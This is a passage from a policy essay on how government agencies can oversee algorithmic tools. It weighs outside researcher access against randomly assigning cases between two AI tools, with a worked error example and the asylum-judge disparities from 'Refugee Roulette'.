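This form of oversight costs the agency less than a second inspectorate, but the agency has to prepare the files and protect the privacy of the people in them. Removing names may not be enough if a rare illness or an unusual factory identifies somebody, so agencies often admit a few approved researchers instead of publishing everything. Those researchers then have a reason not to offend the agency that controls their access. Outsiders also choose what interests them, which leaves dull programmes and small groups with less protection.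 They have no duty to come back next year, so an agency that relies on them has made nobody responsible for checking.

### Random assignment of tools and teams

An agency can also assign cases to tools or teams by lottery. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman support a version of this idea in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They argue that an arbitrary decision is not always a serious wrong in itself, but becomes one when the same arbitrary rule shuts a person out across a whole field. Adding randomness gives that person a chance somewhere. Shomik Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson extend the argument to scarce goods in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024). They argue that an algorithm's uncertain ranking is a weak reason to give the same people nothing every time.

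For an inspection agency, the lottery stops the same plants from benefiting year after year, but it doesn't reduce the number of violations missed in any one year. Suppose two tools each miss 5% of long-lasting violations, and each tool misses the same ones every time. Examiners always follow the tool, and each plant is inspected once a year. With a single tool, all of that 5% remains hidden after five years. If the agency draws one of the two tools at random each year, a violation that only one of them can detect has a 3% chance of escaping all five inspections (0.5⁵). If the tools' errors are unrelated, about 0.5% of all violations would remain hidden after five years. With an error correlation of 0.77, the figure Spiro found for three companies' forecasts, about 4% would, because the two tools miss mostly the same violations.

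Like choosing some work at random to be done without AI, the lottery lets the agency compare results fairly. It also restores the differences between decision-makers that statisticians need to estimate what happened in cases nobody investigated.

Differences between decision-makers can be severely unfair to the people whose cases they decide. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared asylum decisions by US immigration judges. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88%. The researchers could detect this disparity because the assignment of cases to judges had little to do with their merits, but that also meant applicants' futures depended on which judge they were assigned. Randomising between two AI tools could create the same unfairness on a smaller scale.

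The lottery is therefore easier to defend for choosing which plants to inspect or which tax returns to audit, since the agency can't examine them all and nobody has a right to avoid inspection or audit. A benefit claimant who meets the legal conditions is entitled to the benefit whichever tool is used to assess her file. In her case, the agency could use the lottery only to choose who checks the decision, or it could run both tools and have a person examine the evidence when their results differ.

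An agency that runs two tools needs two contracts, two rounds of testing and staff who know the weaknesses of both. It must also record which tool was used in each case and name an official who is responsible for the result. Otherwise, a person who receives a wrong finding may learn only that the other tool would have given a different result and that nobody chose which tool was used in her case.
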